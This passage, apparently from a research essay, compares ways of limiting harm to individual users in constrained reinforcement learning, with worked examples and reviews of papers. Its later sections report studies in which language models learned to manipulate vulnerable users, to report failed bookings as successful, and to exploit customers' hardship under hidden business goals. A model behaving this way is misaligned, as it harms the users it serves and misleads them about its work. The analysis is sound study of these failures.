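The algorithm sets μ in a new way. If the policy's predicted cost is within the budget when μ is zero, μ stays at zero. Otherwise, the algorithm finds the smallest μ that brings the predicted cost down to the budget, subject to a cap. If the predicted cost jumps past the budget at some value of μ, the agent mixes the policies from either side of the jump. Pandit and his co-authors call this a rectified weight. It depends only on current predictions, so the agent can't use safe rounds to offset later harmful ones.

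In the two-user example, once the predictions are accurate and exploration is negligible, the expected cost to a vulnerable user drops from 20 to 0 when μ reaches 0.2. The agent therefore chooses intensive mode with 10% probability in every round. The primal-dual loop described earlier instead alternated between giving intensive mode to all vulnerable users and to none.

The main version of the algorithm averages cost over all the users who might have arrived, so preventing cancellation between rounds isn't enough to protect each user. The per-context version chooses μ for the user who actually arrived.

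For this version, Pandit and colleagues prove that the one-sided violation over T rounds grows at most in proportion to √(K · T · E), where E bounds the models' total squared prediction error. If E grows slowly, the average violation per user shrinks roughly as 1/√T. The total shortfall in reward has a similar bound, divided by a safety margin δ. Both bounds hold for any sequence of users, even one that an adversary chooses.

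Every user needs a safe option whose expected cost is at least δ below the budget. The average version needs this margin only on average, but it assumes that users arrive independently from a known distribution. Engineers can often provide a safe fallback controller for a machine, but a very sick patient may have no safe option.

The guarantee also limits only the total excess over all users, not the excess for any one of them. Most of this excess can fall on users who arrive while the predictions are still poor. For a rare type of user, the predictions may stay poor for a long time.

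The experiments used a simulated drone and a simulated building. The drone agent saw the starting position and payload and chose one of six controllers, with a budget of 1.75 cm for average overshoot. The building agent saw the weather forecast and chose one of eight thermostat schedules, with a budget for average discomfort. Over ten runs, the method's one-sided violation was 6 to 9 times lower than that of a primal-dual method or a virtual queue, which weights cost by a running total of past violations. Its total performance shortfall on the drone was also lower, at 57 compared with 94 and 88.

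Both of the older methods start with no weight on cost and raise it only when they exceed the budget. On the drone, they took about 10,000 episodes to settle, and more than half of their violations happened during that period. The new method settled within 1,000 episodes, which would be a valuable improvement if each episode were a different person. However, the experiments applied the budget to the average over starting positions or days, so they don't test the per-context version.

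No policy could bring the drone's average overshoot below about 0.44 cm. When the budget fell from 2 cm to 0.5 cm, close to that minimum, the best achievable loss rose from 0.116 to 0.292 and the optimal multiplier rose from 0.11 to 6.04. Learning also slowed. A per-user limit could create the same difficulty for each user whose safest option is close to the limit, even if most other users' safest options are well below it.

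### Limits for groups

Fairness research also treats different kinds of user separately, but it often compares groups instead of capping the harm to each. *Group Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (Satija, Lazaric and colleagues, 2023) requires the expected returns of any two groups to differ by at most ε. In its lending example, a bank's agent decides whether to grant repeated loan applications. The agent maximises the bank's profit, but the constraint applies to the applicants' reward, which is getting loans. Refusals can lower the disadvantaged group's future creditworthiness, so an agent that maximises only profit refuses its members more and more often.

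Their method keeps the gap within ε throughout learning, with high probability. For each pair of groups, it compares an optimistic estimate of one group's return with a pessimistic estimate of the other's, then repeats the comparison with the groups swapped. The agent may use only policies that pass both comparisons. Until it has enough data, it uses a policy that the designer already knows to be fair, such as granting every loan. Assuming that such a policy is known is a strong assumption, but it seems hard to avoid if even the first user must be protected.

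A limit on the gap between groups can also make the better-off group worse off without helping the other. In a maze experiment with small and large simulated robots, the fair algorithms delayed the small robots' learning until the large ones could reliably reach the goal. Satija and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest changing the environment to help the worse-off group.

Requiring equal returns doesn't limit harm either. In the two-user example, giving everyone intensive mode earns a return of 10 from both types, so it satisfies the rule even though each vulnerable user suffers a cost of 20. Applying the rule to cost would work better here. If the expected costs of the two types could differ by at most 1, the agent would choose the same policy as under a per-user limit of 2. But if intensive mode had a cost of 20 for every user, the rule would permit it because the costs would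 be equal.

Fairness methods also differ in what they measure and when they apply. In *Group Fairness in Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Rewards*, Blandin and Kash (2024) criticise methods that compare groups by the decision-maker's utility, because what benefits a lender may not benefit the borrower. In *Reinforcement Learning with Stepwise Fairness Constraints*, Deng, Sun and colleagues (2022) require fairness between groups at every step, so good treatment later cannot make up for bad treatment now.

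A group limit averages over the people within each group. Suppose an operator sets separate limits for men and women, and 5% of each are vulnerable. If everyone gets intensive mode, the mean cost is 1.95 in both groups, which is within a budget of 2, yet every vulnerable person suffers a cost of 20. Group limits protect individuals only when the groups separate people by the differences that determine harm.

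### A limit on the cost that actually occurs

A per-user limit on expected cost still allows severe harm to individuals. In the example, a vulnerable user has an expected cost of 2 because they face a 10% chance of a cost of 20 and a 90% chance of none. The average would describe this user's treatment reasonably well if they returned many times. But a user who has only one episode incurs a cost of either 20 or zero, and the chance of zero does not help someone who incurs 20.

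A realised-cost constraint rules out this gamble by requiring the cost of every episode to stay within the budget. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, enforce it by adding the remaining budget to the state, as in the earlier treatment of chance constraints, but with discounting. The remaining budget z starts at d, and after a step with cost c it becomes

z ← (z − c)/γ,

where γ is the discount factor for cost. Costs can't be negative, so once z falls below zero, it can never recover. Keeping the total cost within d is therefore the same as keeping z at or above zero at every step.

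The method then replaces the ordinary reward with an infinite penalty whenever z is below zero. A policy with any chance of exceeding the budget has an infinite expected penalty, so any policy that never exceeds it scores better. Sootla and colleagues prove that if the best policy for this new problem has a finite expected penalty, it is also the best policy that keeps every episode within the budget. The designer changes only the environment, so any standard learning algorithm can train the agent without a Lagrange multiplier.

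In the earlier example of a patient with two treatment sessions, an intensive session costs 4 with a probability of 20% and 1 otherwise, and the total must not exceed 5. Under a realised-cost limit, the agent always makes the first session intensive, but the second only if the first cost 1. This lowers the expected return by 0.8, compared with 0.6 under a chance limit of 1%, so the extra loss from removing the last 1% of risk is 0.2, which is relatively small in this case.

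Computers can't train on an infinite penalty, so the method uses a large number, n. The rarer the remaining violations are, the larger n must be. If the first session had a cost of 4, a second intensive session adds 4 to the return and has a 20% chance of breaking the limit, so a single penalty deters the agent only if n is above 20. If the chance were one in 1,000, n would have to exceed 4,000. In the paper's double-pendulum task, raising n to 100 led to fewer high-cost episodes, but values of 10,000 and above produced some new ones, probably through numerical errors. The method is therefore least reliable for very rare harms, which are the ones that distinguish this limit from a strict chance constraint.

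*Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar construction, with the accumulated cost in the state. It subtracts λ times the total cost from the return of any episode that exceeds the budget. An infinite λ gives the realised-cost limit. For a chance limit of δ, a finite λ is enough if it is at least G/(δd), where d is the budget and G is the difference in return between the best unconstrained policy and the best policy that never exceeds the budget. In the two-session example, with δ = 1%, this bound is 0.8/(0.01 × 5) = 16. Any λ above 2.5 would stop the agent from taking the risk, so the bound is much higher than necessary here.

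They also point out that a policy that ignores the accumulated cost may be unable to satisfy the limit. For example, an electric car that must never run out of power can't choose a route safely without tracking how much power it has used.

### Experiments with the remaining budget

Sootla and colleagues compared their method, Sauté RL, with CPO and a Lagrangian method on a simulated double pendulum. Both older methods met their average limit by offsetting high costs from some starting positions with low costs from others. Sauté RL applied the same limit to each starting position and had the best overall performance. A per-user limit forbids the same kind of offsetting between users.

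An agent trained without the remaining budget in its state became much too cautious on the double pendulum and left part of its budget unused. In another task, where every episode started from nearly the same position, removing the budget from the state made little difference. An agent that serves varied users probably needs this information more than one whose episodes all start alike.

The evidence for "probability one" is limited. Each method had five training runs, with 100 test episodes per policy. Even 500 episodes without a violation would rule out only violation rates above about 0.6%, at 95% confidence. In a harder navigation task, a few episodes did exceed the limit, and in a few others the agent performed worse in order to stay safe. The method also does nothing to prevent violations during training.

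They also tested a CVaR limit as an approximation to the realised-cost limit, and a significant number of episodes still had high costs. This result is hard to interpret because they set the CVaR parameter to 0.01, which under the paper's formula covers the worst 99% of episodes, although they presumably intended the worst 1%.

More promisingly, one trained policy can handle different budgets, because the budget is the starting value of z. After training with random budgets between 5 and 100, the agent adapted to budgets of 40 and 80 without further training. An operator could therefore give a frail patient a smaller budget, or let patients choose how much risk to accept. That would partly answer the objection that a uniform limit is paternalistic. Some patients accept severe side effects for a chance of recovery, and a uniform limit could deny them the treatment they want.

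### When a realised-cost limit is too strict

With a budget of 2, a realised-cost limit never allows intensive mode for vulnerable users in the example. Robust users still get it every time, so the expected return is 9.80, only 0.02 lower than with a per-user limit on expected cost. The difference is this small only because the agent can predict who will suffer. The table's last column shows the expected return in the earlier population, where all users are alike and intensive mode has a 5% risk of costing 20.

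| Limit of 2 on | Chance that a vulnerable user gets intensive mode | Expected cost to a vulnerable user | Expected return | Expected return if harm is random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cost over all users | 100% | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Expected cost to each user | 10% | 2 | 9.82 | 10 |
| Cost in every episode | 0% | 0 | 9.80 | 6 |

When harm is random, a per-user limit on expected cost allows intensive mode for every user, while a limit on realised cost forbids it for everyone and reduces the expected return to 6. Whether that reduction is justified depends on whether a 5% risk is acceptable when everyone shares it equally. Most medical treatment involves some such risk, and many people would accept it for a large enough benefit. Someone can therefore reject a realised-cost limit in this case and still believe that nobody should bear a high risk for the benefit of others.

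Sometimes no policy can meet the limit. If mild mode had even a one-in-a-million chance of a cost above 2, no policy could guarantee a realised-cost limit of 2. Every policy would have an infinite expected penalty in Sauté RL, so the theorem would no longer apply. Training with a finite n would still produce a policy, but it would only make violations rare, with no set limit on their probability. The problem is common outside simulations because almost every drug has rare severe side effects, and leaving a patient untreated carries risks too. A realised-cost limit best suits quantities the agent controls directly, such as a total dose.

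A per-user limit on expected cost can also be impossible to meet. If a patient's illness causes an expected cost of 3 under every treatment, no policy can meet a limit of 2. The operator could raise the limit for everyone, but this would protect healthier patients less. A more natural solution is to count only the harm the agent adds.

### No worse off than under a baseline

A limit relative to a baseline compares each user's outcome with what it would have been under a reference action, such as the mildest treatment. The agent can always satisfy this limit by choosing the reference action. Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define a person as harmed at a given step if the chosen action leads to a strictly worse outcome for them than the reference action would have. The harm rate is the probability of such harm.

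In the paper's example of this definition, four patients each receive surgery or medication at two steps. The patients are in the same recorded state at each step, so the agent can't tell them apart. Giving surgery to everyone at both steps produces the highest total outcome, 18 + 12 = 30. But at each step, surgery leaves two of the four patients worse off than medication would, so the harm rate is 1/2. If the agent switches to medication at the second step, the total falls only to 18 + 11 = 29, and the harm rate halves to 1/4.

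In this example, a small loss in average outcome prevents a lot of individual harm, but the second policy still harms two patients at the first step. A strict rule that nobody may be worse off would require giving everyone medication at both steps.

The comparison requires a single measure of outcome that includes both benefit and harm. In the two-user example, intensive mode has a higher cost than mild mode even for robust users, so comparing costs alone would rule it out for everyone. If the outcome is return minus cost, intensive mode raises it from 6 to 9 for a robust user and lowers it from 6 to −10 for a vulnerable one. If nobody may be worse off than under mild mode, only robust users get intensive mode, and the expected return is 9.80. But the designer must then decide how much benefit makes up for a unit of harm, a decision that keeping cost separate from reward was meant to avoid.

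The result also depends on the baseline. If intensive mode is the standard treatment and serves as the baseline, continuing to give it to vulnerable users doesn't count as harm, because they are no worse off than before. The baseline should therefore be a treatment that is acceptable in itself, not merely the current one. Li and colleagues also compare outcomes one step at a time, which can distort the result. An operation that makes a patient feel worse this month but much better for years afterwards counts as harm this month.

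### Estimating harm that nobody can observe

A patient who has surgery never reveals how he or she would have done on medication. Data can show the average outcome and the spread of outcomes under each treatment, but the harm rate also depends on how the two outcomes are related within the same person. Li and colleagues assume that they follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. For patients in state x, the harm rate of action a relative to the reference action a′ is then

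HR(x) = Φ((r(x, a′) − r(x, a))/σ), where σ² = σₐ² + σₐ′² − 2ρσₐσₐ′.

Here r is the mean outcome, σₐ and σₐ′ are the standard deviations under the two actions, and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable. Suppose surgery improves the mean outcome by 1 and both standard deviations are 2. The harm rate is then:

| Correlation ρ | Harm rate |
|---|---|
| −1 | 40% |
| 0 | 36% |
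| 0.5 | 31% |
| 0.9 | 13% |
| 1 | 0% |

All these rates are consistent with the same data. If ρ is 1, surgery helps every patient by the same amount. If ρ is −1, the patients who would do best on medication do worst after surgery. No amount of data on which patients received which treatment can distinguish these cases, so Li and his co-authors recommend repeating the analysis with several values of ρ.

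Their training method first estimates the harm rate for each state and action and subtracts β times this rate from the recorded outcome. It then applies a standard learning algorithm to the adjusted outcomes. They tested it on a dataset of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients, each followed for 60 months, with four possible drug combinations. The ranges in the table cover ρ = 0, 0.5 and 1.

| Policy | Expected outcome | Harm rate |
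|---|---|---|
| Historical treatment | 3.35 | 38.3% |
| Trained without a harm penalty | 6.06 | 26.8% |
| β = 3 | 5.32–5.70 | 12.2–13.0% |
| β = 5 | 5.09–5.25 | 8.1–11.3% |
| β = 7 | 4.90–5.10 | 6.5–7.7% |

At β = 7, the harm rate falls by 71–76% and the expected outcome by 16–19%, a larger loss than the paper's phrase "comparable level of overall outcome" suggests. Because nobody can observe individual harm directly, the harm rates are also estimates from the same kind of model that the method trains on. The rates for the first two rows are identical at every value of ρ, even though the formula depends on ρ. Li and colleagues apparently didn't recalculate them, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

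More importantly for a per-user limit, the method penalises harm but doesn't cap it. At β = 5, the agent will choose a treatment that harms 30% of patients in a given state if it raises the expected outcome there by more than 1.5, leaving aside later effects. The paper also describes a capped version, but the cap applies to the harm rate averaged over patients and time, so a low rate for some patients can again offset a high rate for others. To protect each observable type, the designer would have to limit the harm rate separately in every state.

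Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, avoids assuming a value for ρ by calculating the full range of harm rates that the data allow. He considers outcomes that are either good or bad. Let μ₀(x) and μ₁(x) be the probabilities of a good outcome under the old and new treatments for people with observed characteristics x. The fraction of people whom the new treatment harms lies between

E[max(μ₀(x) − μ₁(x), 0)] and E[min(μ₀(x), 1 − μ₁(x))].

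For example, suppose half of users click on a web page under both an old and a new design. Without further information, the new design may have harmed nobody, or harmed half of all users and helped the other half. Now suppose the users form two equally large groups, and the click rate fell from 90% to 70% in one and rose from 10% to 30% in the other. The average is unchanged, but the new design must have harmed between 10% and 20% of all users.

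Better information about users usually narrows the range, but it rarely reveals the exact fraction of users harmed. Kallus proves that the data determine this fraction only if, for almost everyone whose treatment changes, their observed characteristics fully determine the outcome of one of the two treatments. Even choosing the treatment with the better average outcome for each observable group can still harm some people.

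To guarantee a harm limit however the two outcomes are related, an operator can apply it to the upper bound, min(μ₀(x), 1 − μ₁(x)), in each group. In the group whose click rate rose from 10% to 30%, this bound is 10%. A limit of 5% would therefore forbid the new design there, even though it tripled the click rate and may not have harmed anyone.

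## Does an average limit leave a minority harmed?

An average limit protects vulnerable users first only if harming them earns the agent little reward per unit of harm. That was true in the two-user example, where intensive mode added 4 to the return from every user but harmed vulnerable users 20 times as much as robust ones. The objection to average limits is stronger when the agent also gains the most reward from harming the users who suffer most.

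### When harming vulnerable users pays best

Suppose intensive mode adds 100 to the return from a vulnerable user instead of 4, and everything else stays the same. Intensive mode now adds 100/20 = 5 to the return per unit of harm to a vulnerable user, compared with 4 for a robust user. An agent that can observe each user's type will therefore cut harm to robust users first.

| Budget | Robust users given intensive mode | Vulnerable users given intensive mode | Expected cost to a vulnerable user | Expected return over all users |
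|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 20 | 14.8 |
| 1.5 | 53% | 100% | 20 | 13 |
| 1.05 | 5% | 100% | 20 | 11.2 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 50% | 10 | 8.5 |
| 0.1 | 0% | 10% | 2 | 6.5 |

Lowering the budget to 1.05 takes intensive mode away from about 95% of robust users, whom intensive mode barely harms, and protects no vulnerable users. With the original gains, the same budget reduced each vulnerable user's expected cost to 2. Here the operator has to lower the budget to 0.1 to get that result. The earlier crude rule gives the same budget of 0.1. That rule seemed wasteful because it assumed the worst possible distribution of harm, but here the agent's reward favors that distribution.

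A per-user limit of 2 would also give a mean cost of 1.05, but every robust user would get intensive mode and each vulnerable user would get it 10% of the time. The expected return would be 10.3. The average limit raises the expected return to 11.2 with the same total harm by placing 95% of that harm on 5% of users.

Whether this is unfair depends on who receives the reward, although the mathematics is the same either way. If the 100 is the benefit of a harsh drug to very ill patients, it is probably right to keep treating them, as the average limit allows. But if the 100 is revenue or approval ratings, vulnerable users bear the harm while the operator gains.

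The order reverses when the ratio of the gains exceeds the ratio of the costs. With a cost of 20, the gain from a vulnerable user must exceed 80, which may be rare, but with a cost of 3 it only has to exceed 12. So moderately vulnerable groups are more likely to lose their protection this way than extremely vulnerable ones.

### When the mix of users changes

Even with the original gains, how well an average limit protects vulnerable users depends on how many of them there are. When their share rises from 5% to 6%, intensive mode for everyone no longer fits the budget of 2, so the agent has to reduce it for vulnerable users to 88%. If their share continues to grow, each of them gets better protection:

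| Vulnerable share of users | Vulnerable users given intensive mode | Expected cost to a vulnerable user |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 20 |
| 5% | 100% | 20 |
| 6% | 88% | 17.7 |
| 10% | 55% | 11 |
| 20% | 30% | 6 |
| 50% | 15% | 3 |

When the share w of vulnerable users is above 5.3%, a vulnerable user's expected cost is 1 + 1/w, which approaches the budget of 2 only when nearly everyone is vulnerable. If vulnerable users bring in 100, the changing mix hurts robust users instead. When 10% of users are vulnerable, harm to them uses the entire budget and no robust user gets intensive mode.

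Under an average limit, generally no single policy is best for every mix of users, because more harm after one starting state leaves less room for harm after another. Tercan and Ozay use the linear program to study what happens when the starting distribution changes. The distribution appears in the constraints on visit counts, so a policy that meets the limit for one distribution may exceed it for another. In the dual problem, the distribution affects only the objective, so the old dual solution still gives an upper bound on the best return under the new one.

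For example, at a vulnerable share of 6%, the dual solution assigns a value of 9.8 to each robust user, 6 to each vulnerable user and 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 to the budget. If the share rises to 10%, the bound is 0.9 × 9.8 + 0.1 × 6 + 0.4 = 9.82, which equals the best return. But the old policy would now exceed the budget, with a mean cost of 2.67. The old solution gives an estimate of the best return under the new mix with little computation, but it doesn't give a policy that achieves that return. On 100 randomly generated problems, Tercan and Ozay found that the median gap between the bound and the true best return was at most 0.3%, even for starting distributions far from the original.

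They also simulated a pendulum that an agent must balance upright at the surface of water, with limits on time under water and on energy. A pendulum that starts near the top needs little torque, so a policy tuned to such starts could use a lot of torque in other positions and still meet the average energy limit. It exceeded that limit under most other distributions of starting positions. On 33 of 100 random distributions, this policy met both limits and came within 0.01 of the best return. A policy tuned to a uniform distribution did so on 51 and used torque more cautiously.

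An operator could instead look for a policy that stays within the budget for every possible mix of users. One such mix contains only vulnerable users, so their expected cost would have to be within the budget. The same applies to every other type of user, so this requirement is a per-user limit. Tercan and Ozay note that a policy can be robust to every starting distribution if it depends on the starting state, but that finding such a policy means solving a separate problem for each starting state.

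### Language models that targeted 2% of users

Whether agents face the reversed example in practice depends on what they are trained to maximise. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models to earn good ratings from simulated users. They mostly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already received safety training. One round went as follows:

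1. The model talks to simulated users.
2. A second language model plays each user and rates the replies from 1 to 10.
3. The top sixteenth of conversations count as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down.
4. The model trains on these labels.

They repeated this until the ratings stopped rising. In one set of conversations, simulated users asked a chatbot therapist about problems such as gambling, smoking or theft. Background notes described some users as independent and others as gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. The simulation had the gullible or dependent users give high ratings to replies that encouraged their harmful behaviour.

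Even when only 2% of users were gullible or dependent, the model learned to identify them and encourage their harmful behaviour, while still giving the others appropriate advice. In one therapy conversation, a trained model praised a pharmacist's plan to take medication from work and sell it for gambling money. Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters also developed harmful behaviour in tests where all users gave exploitable ratings.

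In a follow-up with equal numbers of both kinds of user, the notes didn't mention gullibility and differed only in whether the user liked red or blue, but the model learned to target the vulnerable users even faster. In another, the opening messages were identical, so the model had to infer the user's type during the conversation. It gave harmful replies in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of conversations with the others. Williams and colleagues expect these rates to depend on the share of vulnerable users, because a model that is unsure of a user's type will take into account how common each type is. This would be another way one user's treatment depends on who the other users are.

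These experiments show that training can produce a policy that harms a very small group when the reward favours doing so. In the therapy conversations, only the vulnerable users gave harmful encouragement good ratings, as in an extreme version of the reversed example. The experiments had no cost or budget, so they don't test an average limit.

A moderate average limit would not have prevented this. If each harmful reply has a cost of 1 and each user gets one reply, harming all the vulnerable 2% gives a mean cost of 0.02, which a limit of 0.05 would permit. A limit of 0.01 would still allow harmful replies to half of the vulnerable users, since the agent would have no reason to harm the other users. A large enough penalty on harm might have stopped the behaviour altogether, but the experiments do not show whether it would.

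Williams and his co-authors also tried adding safety examples to the training data, but this had little effect on harmful behaviour, even when the examples made up as much as 75% of the data. Using another language model to filter out harmful conversations often helped, but it could lead to subtler manipulation. In conversations about booking tickets, the model had originally learned to report failed bookings as successful. With the filter, it stopped doing this but learned to discourage users from booking at all. A cost limit could fail in the same way if the cost doesn't include the subtler harm.

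Standard tests would not have caught the problem either. The model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored about the same on sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and toxicity as it had before training.

The main weakness of this evidence is that language models played all the users, following prompts that specified how to react. Williams and colleagues argue that the results still matter if even a small fraction of real people give feedback of this kind. This is plausible, but the experiments can't establish how large that fraction is or how badly those people would be harmed.

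### Later evidence from commercial assistants

In April 2025, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that was too sycophantic. OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy* explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Willison (2025) quotes the company's view that this and other changes together weakened the influence of its main reward signal. This supports the concern about training on user ratings but doesn't replicate the finding about minorities. OpenAI also says it tests candidate models on a small number of users and judges the models by aggregate measures, including the same kind of ratings. Such measures can look good even if a few people fare badly.

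*The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether commercial models exploit a customer's vulnerability when a business gives them a reason to. The study gave 15 language models the role of customer assistant. In one scenario, an airline customer who is short of money asks whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. Without further instructions, one model recommended the refund in all 20 attempts. When given hidden instructions from the airline to promote the voucher, it cited the customer's tight finances as a reason to take the voucher.

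They repeated this across 540 scenarios and collected 619,600 replies. In each case, they found out which option the model preferred and made the other option the hidden goal. They compared customers who disclosed a vulnerability with matched customers who said the opposite, such as that money was not an issue. For both groups, they measured how much the hidden goal increased the model's use of a customer's situation to sway them. The targeting effect is how much larger this increase was for vulnerable customers than for matched ones.

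Of the 15 models, 14 pushed the hidden goal and 12 targeted customers in distress or under financial strain. Among the nine open models, the targeting effect was 6.7 percentage points for distress and 10.4 for financial strain. These effects rose to 11.6 and 15.8 when the instructions also promised the model points for success. Customers who knew little about the subject were exploited slightly less than those who knew more, and having nobody to talk to made no difference. Two newer GPT models showed no significant targeting of vulnerable customers, so a model that can recognise vulnerability need not exploit it.

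Jiang and colleagues prompted their models instead of training them, and used synthetic customers. They also measured how replies were argued, not how often vulnerable customers ended up with the worse option. They cite a study of more than 10,000 people in which a model's tendency to manipulate didn't reliably predict how successfully it manipulated.

Another experiment they cite, by Sabour and colleagues, did measure people's choices. When advisers based on GPT-4o had a hidden objective, the odds that participants chose the inferior option rose five- to eightfold, yet participants still rated the advisers as helpful. This is a good reason not to measure harm by user satisfaction, but it doesn't show how the harm was distributed among participants.

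### Unsafe replies within an average limit

Other researchers have trained language models under an actual average limit, although their results concern prompts, not people. *Safe RLHF* (2023) trained a model to be helpful while limiting the average harmfulness of its replies. It limited the average because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that every possible reply is safe. This was a practical choice, not a claim that safe replies to some people make up for unsafe replies to others.

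Peng and colleagues started with a language model whose average cost was already within the limit, even though nearly half of its replies were unsafe. Further training under the average limit did not make it safer. The Lagrange multiplier does not rise while the average cost is within the limit, however many individual replies are unsafe.

The average limit failed partly because the safety boundary was set at zero, so safe replies had negative costs that could offset the positive costs of unsafe ones. A rectified cost, max(C, 0), removes this offset by giving no credit for being safer than necessary. In each batch, training rewards all replies for being helpful and penalises only the unsafe ones for their cost. This reduced the number of unsafe replies where the average limit had failed.

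Peng and colleagues prove that limiting the mean of the rectified cost to zero is equivalent to requiring every reply to be safe. In their earlier example of two replies with costs of −10 and 5, the rectified costs are 0 and 5. Their mean of 2.5 exceeds a limit of zero but would meet a limit of 3. With a positive limit, harmless replies can still offset harmful ones. Rectification also makes no difference in the two-user example, where no cost is negative.

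### Convex costs

Defenders of the average limit can go further and argue that the mistake is treating 20 units of harm to one person as no worse than one unit to each of 20 people. The designer can correct this and keep the average limit by using a convex cost function, which makes each additional unit count for more than the last. If each episode's cost is squared, an episode with a cost of 20 counts as 400, while one with a cost of 1 still counts as 1.

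Squaring the cost works well in the reversed example. A vulnerable user now brings in 100/400 = 0.25 per unit of squared cost, compared with 4 for a robust user, so the agent protects vulnerable users first. The order would reverse again only if the gain from a vulnerable user exceeded 1,600. With a budget of 4, the square of the original 2, robust users keep intensive mode, and each vulnerable user gets it about 15% of the time and has an expected cost of 3.05.

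Squaring the costs is less effective when vulnerability is moderate. If intensive mode has a cost of 3 for a vulnerable user and adds 40 to the return, the gain is 40/9 ≈ 4.4 per unit of squared cost. The gain from a robust user is only 4, so the agent would still cut intensive mode for robust users first. Cubing the costs would fix this case, but a higher power has its own disadvantages. The table uses the original gain of 4 and raises the budget of 2 to the same power as the cost. Its last column refers to the earlier population in which everyone is alike and intensive mode has a 5% chance of a cost of 20.

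| Cost function | Expected cost to a vulnerable user, 5% vulnerable | Expected cost to a vulnerable user, 1% vulnerable | Expected return if harm is random |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| C² | 3.05 | 15.05 | 6.76 |
| C³ | 0.35 | 1.75 | 6.08 |

Convex costs reduce the dependence on the user mix but don't remove it. With squared costs, the agent can still give intensive mode to every vulnerable user if they make up less than about 0.75% of the population, compared with 5.3% for ordinary costs. With a budget of 4 on the mean squared cost, a group with share w can have an expected cost of at most 2/√w per member, so the guarantee weakens as the group gets smaller. For a group of 5%, the limit is 8.9, whereas a budget of 2 on the ordinary mean cost only limits it to 40. For a group of 1%, the limits are 20 and 200. The operator doesn't need to know who the vulnerable users are to get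 this improvement.

The pendulum experiment shows that a convex cost can leave rare cases unprotected. Its energy cost was already proportional to the square of the torque, yet the policy tuned to starts near the top still used too much torque elsewhere. However, that cost squared the torque at each step, not the total over an episode. Ten steps with a cost of 1 each give 10 if the designer squares each cost before adding them, but 100 if the designer squares their sum. To limit harm that builds up in a person, the designer needs to square the sum, and the agent has to keep track of the harm so far.

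Squared costs are also harder to estimate. In a batch of 100 episodes, one intensive episode with a vulnerable user adds 4 to the measured mean, equal to the whole budget.

The more basic problem is that a limit on squared episode costs, like any limit on the overall distribution of episode costs, treats bad luck and lasting vulnerability alike. This is why it lowers the expected return so much when everyone shares the same 5% risk. The designer can avoid this by squaring each user's expected cost instead:

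Σ ρ(u) · (Eᵤ[C])² ≤ 4, summing over all types u.

This constraint is convex in the visit counts, so the problem is still tractable when it is small and fully known. It allows intensive mode for everyone when the risk is random, because 1.95² is about 3.8. But it requires the designer to know users' types, as a per-user limit does. It also protects vulnerable users less than squaring episode costs does, because a small chance of severe harm counts for less. In the two-user example, each vulnerable user would get intensive mode 39% of the time and have an expected cost of 7.8, nearly four times the original budget.

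## Does limiting the worst episodes protect the most vulnerable people?

A limit on the worst episodes, like squaring each episode's cost, gives harm from bad luck and harm from lasting vulnerability the same weight. A CVaR limit can still protect vulnerable people because it caps the average harm to every sufficiently large group, including groups the operator has never thought of. But the worst episodes don't always happen to the most vulnerable people, and an agent may meet the limit mainly by reducing harm that everyone risks equally.

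### The same users over 20 episodes

When everyone is in intensive mode, the same 5% of users in the first of the two populations introduced at the start have a cost of 20 in every episode. In the second population, every user has a 5% chance of that cost in each episode. All other episodes have a cost of 1.

Because the pooled episode costs have the same distribution in both, no average, chance or CVaR limit can tell the populations apart. After each user has had 20 episodes, though, their histories look very different:

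| Episodes with a cost of 20 | Share of users if vulnerability is lasting | Share of users if harm is random |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 36% |
| 1 | 0% | 38% |
| 2 | 0% | 19% |
| 3 | 0% | 6% |
| 4 to 19 | 0% | 1.6% |
| 20 | 5% | Almost 0% |

In the first population, each vulnerable user has a total cost of 400 and everyone else has 20. In the second, the average total is 39, and fewer than one user in 60 has a total above 77. An operator with returning users can therefore tell the two populations apart by adding up each user's costs before measuring the tail. The worst 10% of these totals average 210 in the first population and 76 in the second.

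Counting the people who ever suffer serious harm would reverse the ranking. They make up 5% of users in the first population and 64% in the second, so a limit on the number of victims would favour harming the same few people every time.

### What each limit guarantees to a group

Suppose costs can't be negative, and a group with a mean cost of m accounts for a share w of episodes. As shown earlier, a limit of d on the average cost caps m at d/w, because the group's costs can't exceed the total. By the same argument, a limit of δ on the probability of serious harm caps the group's probability at δ/w. If w is δ or less, the limit allows serious harm of any severity in every one of the group's episodes.

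*Treatment Effect Risk* (2022) gives an equivalent definition of CVaR that implies the earlier caps on a group's mean cost under a CVaR limit d. CVaR is the highest mean cost obtainable by reweighting the episodes so that none counts for more than 1/α times its normal weight. Counting only the episodes of a group with share w multiplies their weight by 1/w. If w is at least α, this reweighting is allowed, so the group's mean cost m is at most the CVaR, which is at most d. If w is less than α, adding enough other episodes to reach a share α gives a mean of at least w · m/α, even if those episodes have zero cost. That mean is also at most d, so m is at most αd/w.

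The table compares these bounds with the best policies in the example of robust and vulnerable users, assuming the agent can see each user's type.

| Limit | Bound for a 5% group | Result for a 5% group | Bound for a 1% group | Result for a 1% group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cost of at most 2 | Mean cost of 40 | 20 | Mean cost of 200 | 20 |
| Serious harm in at most 1% of episodes | 20% chance of serious harm | 20% | 100% chance of serious harm | 100% |
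| Mean cost of at most 2 in the worst 10% | Mean cost of 4 | 2.1 | Mean cost of 20 | 10.5 |

All the results are within the bounds. The result under the chance limit equals its bound because robust users never suffer serious harm, which leaves the whole allowance for vulnerable users. Under the CVaR limit, vulnerable users incur only about half the permitted cost because robust users, at a cost of 1 each, account for nearly half of the total cost in the tail.

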